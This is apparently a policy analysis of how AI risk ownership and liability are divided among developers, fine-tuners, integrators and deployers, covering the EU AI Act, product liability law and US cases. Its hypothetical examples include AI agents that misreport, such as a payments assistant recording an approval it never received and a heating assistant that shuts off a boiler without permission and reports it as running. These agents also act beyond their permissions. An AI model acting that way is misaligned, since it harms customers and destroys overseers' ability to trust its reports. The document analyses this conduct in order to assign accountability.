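Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general pattern in which workers answer for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the AI system. Such a worker cannot be the risk owner under ISO's definition. The study shows how the asymmetry arises but not how common it is, since the researchers chose the three fields as contrasting cases. They interviewed no executives, and the systems included older software such as automated underwriting and shift scheduling. The bankers also described having to explain refusals, which is not the same as being blamed for a loss.

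A restored approval step at the bank could easily create a crumple zone. A clerk who must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If one payment in 10,000 were a wrongful transfer, the clerk would see one about every 25 working days, after thousands of correct payments. The clerk could easily miss it and would be on record as having approved it.

On the deployer view, the organisation owns the risk and the clerk is only one of its controls. If the bank names an individual, it should be someone who can hire more clerks, narrow the assistant's permissions or withdraw it. Managers do not always choose that person. In September 2026 a panel article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended naming "a human accountable for every decision", and also governing the whole system, including its developers. SmarterArticles observes that naming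 a person is much easier than setting up a working arrangement among several firms.

Firms, like individuals, can become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A small deployer that is held responsible for a model it can't inspect or change is in much the same position as the banker who apologises for a refused loan.

### Keeping the deployer first and bringing suppliers in

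Reed and colleagues propose a middle position in which the deployer, which they call the user, remains primarily responsible to the regulator because it governs the setting in which the AI system acts on its behalf. But they argue that regulating only deployers leaves them liable for risks they cannot understand or control. Suppliers should therefore also be accountable, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented, without reducing the deployer's responsibility.

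Their mildest proposal is for regulators to publish guidance on what deployers should find out from their suppliers. Suppliers would not have to comply, but would find it harder to refuse. Regulators could go further and require deployers to secure particular contract terms, as SYSC 8 already does for outsourcing, or regulate the suppliers directly.

The UK can do this in finance. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, run scenario tests and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to come under the regime by the end of 2026. However, the regime is meant to prevent disruption across the financial system, and a model can take money from one bakery's tax reserve without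 disrupting anything else. Reed and colleagues also warn that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and that regulators may lack the expertise to understand what suppliers tell them.

Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Deployers already accept that an employee may occasionally go rogue, and they would have to accept the same of an agent. This standard is familiar to banks, but employees' mistakes are often independent of one another, whereas a fault in a shared model can appear at every bank that uses it. Each bank might judge its own losses tolerable while total losses across banks kept growing. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to watch for patterns across firms, probably using AI systems.

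Microsoft, which sells AI services to regulated firms, funded the research. Such a supplier benefits when deployers remain primarily responsible, but not when its customers' regulators also oversee it.

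## The case for splitting ownership by role

The third view gives each firm ownership of the part of the risk that it knows about and can control. In the payments case, if either the bank or the developer were the sole owner, it would be accountable for a failure that only the other could fix, because the bank could not retrain the model and the developer could not bring back the clerk. Under split ownership, the developer would own the model's tendency to misreport, the fine-tuner the effect of its training on the model's refusals, the integrator the payment permissions, and the bank the approval step. Each would have both the accountability and the authority that ISO requires of an owner, but only for its own part.

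### Deciding which part belongs to whom

A guide from the University of California, Berkeley, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that an organisation take on a risk-management task if it has, or could develop, enough information and capability to act constructively. It recommends the same if the organisation has much more information or capability than others in the value chain.

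The rule can give two firms the same task. If the fine-tuner and the integrator could both test whether the fine-tuned model still refuses improper requests, both should. Lacking such a test does not excuse a firm that could have built one. But the guide is voluntary and aimed mainly at developers of the largest models, so it puts little pressure on a fine-tuner or a bank.

In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, the software trade body BSA wants lawmakers to fit each company's duties to its role and to impose none over things outside its control. It cites privacy law as a precedent because it distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. Privacy law doesn't divide responsibility evenly, though. The Dutch tax authority had to answer for its scoring system because it had chosen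 to use it, which is closer to the view that the deployer owns the risk. BSA's members also sell software, so they benefit from a rule that limits what suppliers answer for. But NTIA, which has no products to sell, also wanted both developers and deployers to be accountable.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Teichmann (2026) derives the division from four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the payments case, they point to different firms. The developer controlled the original training and was best able to repair the model, while the bank profited from the assistant and could best foresee what would happen without a clerk. The principles are easier to apply to one cause at a time than to the whole loss.

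### A matrix of layers and tasks

Cloud-computing companies have long used tables to divide security tasks between themselves and their customers. Microsoft has published a version for AI, *Artificial intelligence (AI) shared responsibility model*, which divides an AI product into three layers. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. All four causes in the payments case fit within Microsoft's version.

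| Layer | Examples of tasks | Cause in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Training users, setting usage policy, controlling access | The bank dropped the approval step |
| Application | Designing the application, connecting plug-ins and data, running its safety systems | The integrator gave access to every account |
| Platform | Governing training data, tuning the model, running the model's safety systems | The developer's training left a tendency to misreport, and the fine-tuner weakened the refusals |

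The division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. A customer that runs its own model on Microsoft's computers is responsible for much of the platform layer. If it buys a finished assistant, Microsoft is responsible for most of the two lower layers, but the customer still has to train its staff and decide what they may use the assistant for.

A matrix like this makes a good checklist. The fine-tuner in the payments case had no register entry for weakened refusals, and anyone filling in the model safety row would have noticed that no one was assigned to it. However, Microsoft designed its matrix for one supplier and one customer, so a chain of four firms would need a larger one. The rows also list tasks, and assigning an owner to each task may still leave no one responsible for the outcome.

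### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The European Union's AI Act is the most complete legal version of the role-based view. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models (its term for foundation models), providers of AI systems, and deployers. The table applies these roles to the payments case, assuming the bank also offers its assistant in the EU.

| Role in the Act | Firm in the payments case | Main duties | Apply from |
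|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer, if its model qualifies | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Integrator, or the bank if the assistant carries its name | Risk management, documentation, accuracy, design for human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
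| Deployer of a high-risk system | Bank | Following instructions, human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 53 covers every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must also tell the firms that build on its model what the model is for, which uses are acceptable, how to integrate it, where the training data came from, and how the developer selected that data. The aim is for those firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

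Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

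*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that developers who follow a voluntary code of practice must always assess four risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also test the model as part of an agent, with tools attached. Such a test might well have caught the payments model claiming approval it did not have. But the developer's duty is to reduce risks on the scale of the EU market, and one bakery's missing tax money is far below that scale.

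For integrators and deployers, most duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues write that an AI system can qualify as high-risk by being part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or by having an intended use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying invoices, so the payments assistant would fall outside the category even though it could empty a customer's account. The last two rows of the table would then not apply to it.

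The deployer's duties for a high-risk system come close to ownership of its use. The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, a standard that a clerk with 72 seconds for each payment and no power to pause the assistant would be unlikely to meet.

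A firm can also change roles. Under Article 25, a downstream firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank started using the assistant's records of paid invoices to decide which sole traders get loans, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the integrator would no longer be the provider of that system.

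The integrator would still have to help. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires the original provider in such a case to supply adequate technical documentation, warn about known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The integrator could therefore avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms, while the bank took on a provider's obligations for a system it did not build.

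Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, access and help it needs to comply. The Omnibus names AI models among the things supplied and makes a breach of these duties punishable by a fine. A fine-tuner that sells a model to the maker of a loan-scoring system would have to sign such an agreement, but the fine-tuner in the payments case would not.

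The Omnibus also delayed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Until December 2027, the Act is therefore closer in practice to the developer view than to a division by role.

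Supervision is divided too. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, in most cases, the systems that developers build on their own models. National authorities supervise most other systems and their deployers. If the payments assistant were high-risk, investigating all four causes would probably take at least two regulators.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Fine-tuners are the hardest firms to place in this scheme. A firm that changes a model's weights has in a sense made a new model, but giving every such firm a developer's duties would burden thousands of small businesses. Under the core test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream firm becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes a significant change if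 the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

The size of that threshold is easiest to see from an example. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens computing operations. The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text:

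6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 3 million tokens of banking conversations takes about 6 × 10¹⁷, or roughly one two-millionth of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens differs. To become a provider under the rule of thumb, the fine-tuner would have to train on 6 trillion tokens.

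Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for fine-tuners that cannot be expected to know or estimate how much computation the original training took. According to the law firm Freshfields, these are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The model in the example is below the systemic-risk line, so its fallback threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or 174 billion tokens of fine-tuning. That is about one thirty-fifth of the threshold for a firm that knows the true figure, but still almost 58,000 times what the banking fine-tune used.

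The Commission expects fine-tuners to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they need to document only their own changes and new training data. This saves a small firm from describing a model it did not train. But the effect of new training on a model's refusals also depends on what the model learned before, so a description of the banking conversations might not reveal that the refusals had weakened.

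Legal duties also depend on who does the fine-tuning. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to downstream firms. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. If the developer had trained the model on those 3 million tokens, its duties as a provider would have covered the change. Because a separate firm did the training, probably nobody had those duties for the change.

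Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since experiments have shown that very small fine-tunes can weaken refusals. Teichmann suggests also considering how far the behaviour has changed and whether the model now has a high-risk use. A fine-tuner could put the same 1,000 improper requests to the model before and after training and count the refusals. In the Commission's defence, a firm can work out its computation before it starts training, whereas people would argue over which requests to use and how large a drop in refusals matters.

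The rule of thumb is also not the whole test, because the guidelines are not binding and what counts as significant is still assessed case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission could in principle decide that a small fine-tune had raised a model's systemic risk. That decision would be harder to justify for the banking fine-tune, which left the model about as general and capable as before but less likely to refuse requests.

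### Failures that arise from the combination

Splitting ownership by role could leave no one owning the combined risk, as happened with the four firms' risk registers, and that risk can be large. In the earlier example, the bank's assistant made 2 million payments a year, and without the clerk about 200 of them were wrongful. Suppose the fine-tuning had made wrongful attempts ten times as common, and a narrow permission would have blocked nine in ten of them. The clerk, as before, would have caught 95% of the rest. Without the fine-tuning, and with the narrow permission and the clerk in place, the bank could have expected one wrongful transfer every ten years.

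| Change | Expected wrongful transfers per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 |
| Wide permission alone | 1 |
| No clerk alone | 2 |
| All three | 200 |

Each firm could assess its own change, assume the other safeguards held, and reasonably accept one or two wrongful transfers a year. The three increases add up to about 4, but the real total is 200 because the effects multiply. About 196 of those transfers come from the interaction and are not counted in any firm's share.

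Better information from the developer would not be enough to prevent this. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risks arise only once a model runs inside a particular agent with particular tools, so somebody has to keep managing them after deployment. They think the AI Act relies too heavily on downstream firms to do this using information from suppliers. Those firms may get the information too late or in too little detail, and may lack the technical means to monitor or override an agent.

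The Act assigns no role to some contributors. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of firms that supply an agent's tools but are neither model providers nor system providers. In the payments case, the company behind the payment software could have required a separate confirmation before any transfer from a tax reserve. The Act reaches such companies mainly through their contracts with the providers of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that regulators already collect. This could reveal patterns across the market, but it would probably not alert anyone to one bank's decision to drop a clerk.

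### How engineers see their part

Dividing responsibility may also change what people think their job includes. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). They asked about responsible AI guidelines, under which engineers are expected to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought questions about harm were beyond their power or ability to address, or were not their responsibility.

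Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate components that people can develop and reuse independently. An engineer can work on a component without knowing which product will use it. This is efficient, but it also makes it natural to assume that the next person in the chain will deal with any harm, or that the previous one already has. Some of the remaining work went to low-status staff. In the payments case, the fine-tuner's engineers could have seen refusals as the developer's concern and wrongful payments as the bank's.

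This is a serious problem for the role-based view, since a law that assigns duties by component could reinforce the habit. But the interviews show only how engineers described their responsibilities, not how often harm resulted or whether a different division would have prevented it. Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that assume someone can see and control the whole system. They would rather start from each person's position in the chain and ask what that person owes to others inside and outside it. They don't conclude that each engineer should answer for the whole product.

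### Making the whole system one firm's job

Defenders of the role-based view can reply that looking after the combination is itself a role. The integrator is the obvious candidate because it chooses the model, the tools and the permissions. The AI Act takes this approach by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks of the whole system throughout its life. With the right information, the integrator in the payments case could have worked out the figure of 200 before the bank dropped the clerk.

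The Act also connects the roles. The provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions, including the measures for human oversight, and the deployer must follow them. The integrator had told nobody that its wide permission depended on the clerk. If the assistant had been high-risk and its instructions had called for a clerk, the bank could not lawfully have dropped that check just because customers complained of delays. Firms could write the same duties into a contract for any system, along with a duty to warn one another before changing a safeguard.

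Dividing ownership by role can still leave a task with more than one owner. Under the Berkeley rule, several firms might have had to test the fine-tuned model, and any of them could have found the weakened refusals. Duplicated work costs money, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some safeguards, such as those against prohibited content, work better in the model than in every product built on it. Duplication makes most sense for failures that cost little to test for and would do serious harm if missed.

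This is a good reply to the objection that splitting ownership leaves the combined risk without an owner, but it gives the integrator a difficult job. The integrator cannot retrain the model, and it may be a small company dealing with a large developer and a large bank. To own the combined risk in ISO's sense, the integrator would need real authority over that risk, such as a contractual right to suspend the assistant if the bank removed the clerk. Few banks would readily give a supplier that right. The bank could own the combined risk instead, since it can switch the assistant off, but it would need far more information from its suppliers. Either way, one firm would own the risk of the whole system while the others owned the risks of their parts, which partly concedes the case for a single owner.

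The baker would still not know which firm to ask for the money. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue over a breach, so they must bring any claims under other laws. When duties are divided among four firms, regulators can see what each should have done, but a customer who had no part in the arrangement may have to work out which of them failed.

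## The case for one party answering to the injured and recovering from the others

On the fourth view, one firm should pay for the whole loss, so that the baker does not have to find out which firm failed. That firm then has recourse against the others for what each should contribute. The firms have the contracts, logs and lawyers, so they are better placed than the baker to argue about causes.

The £18,000 went to a supplier that the bakery did owe. Suppose the bakery lost £6,000 through a tax penalty, the cost of an emergency loan and an order it had to turn down for lack of cash. Suppose also that a court would put 30% of the blame on the bank, 30% on the integrator, 20% on the fine-tuner and 20% on the developer.

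### Joint and several liability, and channelling

Under several liability, each firm owes the baker only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the baker can claim the full £6,000 from any liable firm, and that firm can then seek contributions from the rest. Under channelling, the law names one firm in advance, and the baker can claim only from that firm. The difference matters most when one of the firms cannot pay, for example if the fine-tuner has gone bankrupt.

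| Rule | Whom the baker can claim from | What the baker receives | Who bears the fine-tuner's £1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Each firm, for its share | £4,800 | The baker |
| Joint and several liability | Any liable firm, for everything | £6,000 | The other three firms |
| Channelling to the bank | The bank, for everything | £6,000 | The bank |

Joint and several liability lets the baker choose which of several firms to sue, which helps if one is bankrupt or abroad. But the baker still has to show that the chosen firm is liable. Channelling puts liability on one firm, so everyone knows beforehand whom to sue and the firm knows what to insure against. However, the baker has nobody else to turn to if that firm fails.

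Nuclear law is the standard example of channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accident damage, whether or not it was at fault. People living nearby cannot sue the company that built the reactor, even if one of its parts caused the accident. In return, countries may cap what the operator owes. They must also make it hold insurance or other financial security. Countries in the revised Paris system set the operator's liability at €700 million or more.

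The operator of a nuclear plant can recover only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or from a person who caused the damage on purpose. This arrangement suited reactor builders, which did not want to risk ruin over a single accident. It also let insurers put all the cover they could offer behind one policy for each plant.

Nuclear law's channelling of liability to the operator would be hard to copy for AI. A nuclear operator needs a licence and runs a plant at a fixed address, and the world has only a few hundred reactors. A company can start using a foundation model in an afternoon. If the law channelled liability to deployers, it would often fall on small firms without adequate insurance. There are far fewer developers, and the largest could afford to pay, but they would then be paying for harm caused by a bank's decision to drop its clerk.

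### The European Union's rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, mixes the two approaches. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.)

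A different accident illustrates the directive better, because the directive mainly covers physical harm. Suppose a home-heating assistant running on a fine-tuned foundation model turns off a boiler without permission and reports that the boiler is running. The pipes freeze and burst, flooding a family's flat.

| Firm | When it is liable to the family |
|---|---|
| Firm that sells the assistant under its own name | As the manufacturer, even if another company built the assistant |
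| Integrator that built the assistant | As a manufacturer |
| Model developer | As a component maker, if the model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Fine-tuner | As a component maker, or as a manufacturer if it substantially modified a finished product |
| Importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | If it cannot name a liable firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

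Firms liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable, so the family can claim everything from whichever is easiest to reach. No contract can limit what a liable firm owes the family, and a third party's mistake does not reduce it. The firm that pays can then pursue the others under national law. Distributors are liable only as a last resort, which channels claims towards manufacturers and importers. A deployer that only uses a product is not among the liable parties, but one that puts its own name on the product or develops it for its own use is.

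A fine-tuner's liability depends partly on how its training changed the risk. Under the directive, product-safety rules determine what counts as a substantial modification. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Training that weakens a model's refusals might meet this test however little computation it took. The AI Act's rule of thumb is based on computation, and the banking fine-tune fell short of it by a factor of about two million.

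If the developer authorised the modification, for example by selling fine-tuning as a service, the change would probably count as within the developer's control. The developer could not then escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after it released the model. If the fine-tuner acted alone, it could avoid liability as a modifier by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product its training did not affect. That would be hard to prove, since training can change behaviour throughout a model.

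The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the software's maker is not. An integrator that used a university's freely published model would therefore have nobody to recover from under the directive. A company that published weights to attract customers to its paid services might find it harder to claim the exemption.

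### Proving that a model was defective

A family with a flooded flat could hardly prove on its own that a language model was defective. The directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lightens it. Once the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, it can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The manufacturer may also have to compile new documents.

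The court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If a heating assistant turns off the boiler and reports that it is on, that might well count as an obvious malfunction.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. The family then need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The European Union gives machine learning as an example in the preamble, and adds that a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining an AI system's specific characteristics. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

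The manufacturer also has a defence that could matter for deceptive models: it is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the firm itself knew. A developer could argue that no existing test would have exposed its model's tendency to misreport. But under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harmful behaviour. Courts will have to decide how the defence applies to such products.

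### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many started late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Germany and Italy, had draft laws, and seven, including France and Ireland, were at an earlier stage. The other five, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain, had made no publicly known progress.

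Sweden was one of the twelve. A parliamentary committee backed the Swedish bill on 19 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), but the bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline.

If a country is late in writing a directive into national law, an injured person normally cannot rely on it against a private company in the meantime. Courts must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay, but relying on either is less simple than suing the manufacturer under a new law.

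The rules will also vary somewhat between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it with one existing exception. Finland and Sweden also propose a less demanding test for when proof is too difficult, which might conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. The owner of a flooded flat could therefore have a better chance of compensation in Finland than in Germany.

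### Why the directive would not help the baker

None of this would help the baker recover the £6,000, even in the EU. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without any such damage, and it excludes property used only for work. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand are likewise liable for injuries a defect causes, but not for lost money.

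The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in claims under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over such rules. One Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison fits the flooded flat, but the revised directive already covers exploding chargers. It is harder to decide what to do about losses like the baker's.

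British payments law offers the baker more. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must generally refund a payment its customer did not authorise, and it can then recover from another payment firm or intermediary that was responsible. If the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that they did. This matters because the assistant recorded an approval the baker never gave. But the bank might argue that the baker authorised the assistant's payments in advance by switching it on, and a refund would not necessarily cover the tax penalty or the lost order.

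Customers who bring their own agents may have less protection. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase began blocking outside AI agents from its customers' accounts in October 2026. The bank had warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by late November, Citi and Bank of America were also warning customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes. If the baker had used an outside agent at one of these banks, the baker would have had to pursue the agent's seller rather than the bank.

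### Three American cases

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, and three cases have tested whether a claimant can reach an AI supplier.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, the supplier, for discrimination by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In July 2024 the court allowed part of the new complaint to proceed, accepting as plausible that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

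Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains how the court distinguished software makers that act as an employer's agent from those that don't. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together, but only if their applications had gone through Workday's own AI.

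The case is still undecided. A judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). In November, Workday asked the court to split the group of 15,000 people into individual suits, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

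The claims in Mobley have reached the supplier, Workday, but the applicants still have to work out where in the supply chain any discrimination arose. The court has left open whether it came from Workday's algorithms or from the employers' preferences. Strydom also reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over the employers' applicant data, because Workday did not control it, and that some of Workday's bias tests are legally privileged. The EU directive's disclosure rules would not help in a case like this, because the directive does not cover discrimination alone.

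*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved a defendant, Google, whose position was closer to that of a foundation model developer. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the chatbot's maker, its founders and Google, alleging that the product was defective and that Google had supplied technology for it and helped build it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting the harm. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

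California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case follows several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and models, including one in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case is too recent for a ruling. It concerns a developer's own conduct, so it may not settle what a developer owes for a product that somebody else built on its model.

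No court has yet ordered a supplier to pay in any of the three cases. The claimants also allege that each supplier did more than sell a general-purpose model. They say Workday screened candidates, Google helped to build the chatbot, and OpenAI ran the tests. A developer that only sold access to the payments model would have a stronger defence than any of them.

### Following the bakery's loss up the chain

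Suppose the bank pays the baker £6,000 and tries to recover the other firms' shares. The bank has a contract with the integrator, the integrator has one with the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner has one with the developer. The bank's contract makes the integrator answer for its suppliers, so the bank can claim £4,200 from the integrator, which is everything except the bank's own 30%.

Contracts like these often limit what can be recovered. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Their indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims, mainly concerned intellectual property. An indemnity against copyright claims would not cover the losses of a bank whose assistant had misused a tax reserve. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

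Suppose the integrator's contract has a similar cap and the bank pays the integrator £150,000 a year. The cap makes no difference to one baker's claim. But the earlier estimate was 200 wrongful transfers a year without the clerk, and if each cost as much as the baker's, the cap would matter a great deal.

| | One loss | 200 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the bank to customers | £6,000 | £1,200,000 |
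| Bank's own share of the blame | £1,800 | £360,000 |
| Bank's claim against the integrator | £4,200 | £840,000 |
| Recovered under the cap | £4,200 | £150,000 |
| Cost left with the bank | £1,800 | £1,050,000 |

With 200 losses, the bank bears 87.5% of the cost although it is only 30% to blame. The integrator pays £150,000, which is less than its own share of £360,000, so it has nothing to recover from its suppliers. The fine-tuner and the developer pay nothing. Even for a single loss, where the cap does not apply, the bank might spend more than £4,200 on lawyers and experts to establish how much each firm contributed.

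The bank could try to bypass these contracts. Under English law, someone who has compensated a victim can claim a contribution from anyone else liable to that victim for the same damage. But the developer may not be liable to the baker, because English negligence law seldom lets people recover purely financial losses from a party they have had no dealings with. The EU directive similarly provides for recourse only against firms that are themselves liable under it.

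The integrator is in what A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls the "squeezed middle". Its customers may demand protections that it cannot obtain from the model provider. It can refuse and perhaps lose the customer, or agree and keep a risk it cannot pass on. Neither choice affects the baker. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit who point out that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

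This is a serious weakness if the aim is to decide who should manage the risk as well as who should pay for it. Recourse is supposed to return the cost to the firms that could have prevented the harm. Under the cap, most of the cost stays with the bank, which cannot retrain the model. The parties could exempt certain losses from the cap or raise it, but a large developer has little reason to offer such terms to a small customer.

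### Insurance and firms that cannot pay

Insurance could cover much of this cost, but some insurers have been trying to avoid covering it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Neither development shows how many policies now exclude AI. Insurers' caution is understandable because a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

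Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would link each AI agent to a legally responsible person. They warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. The EU directive introduces strict liability for software but does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. The European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, four years after the rules begin to apply.

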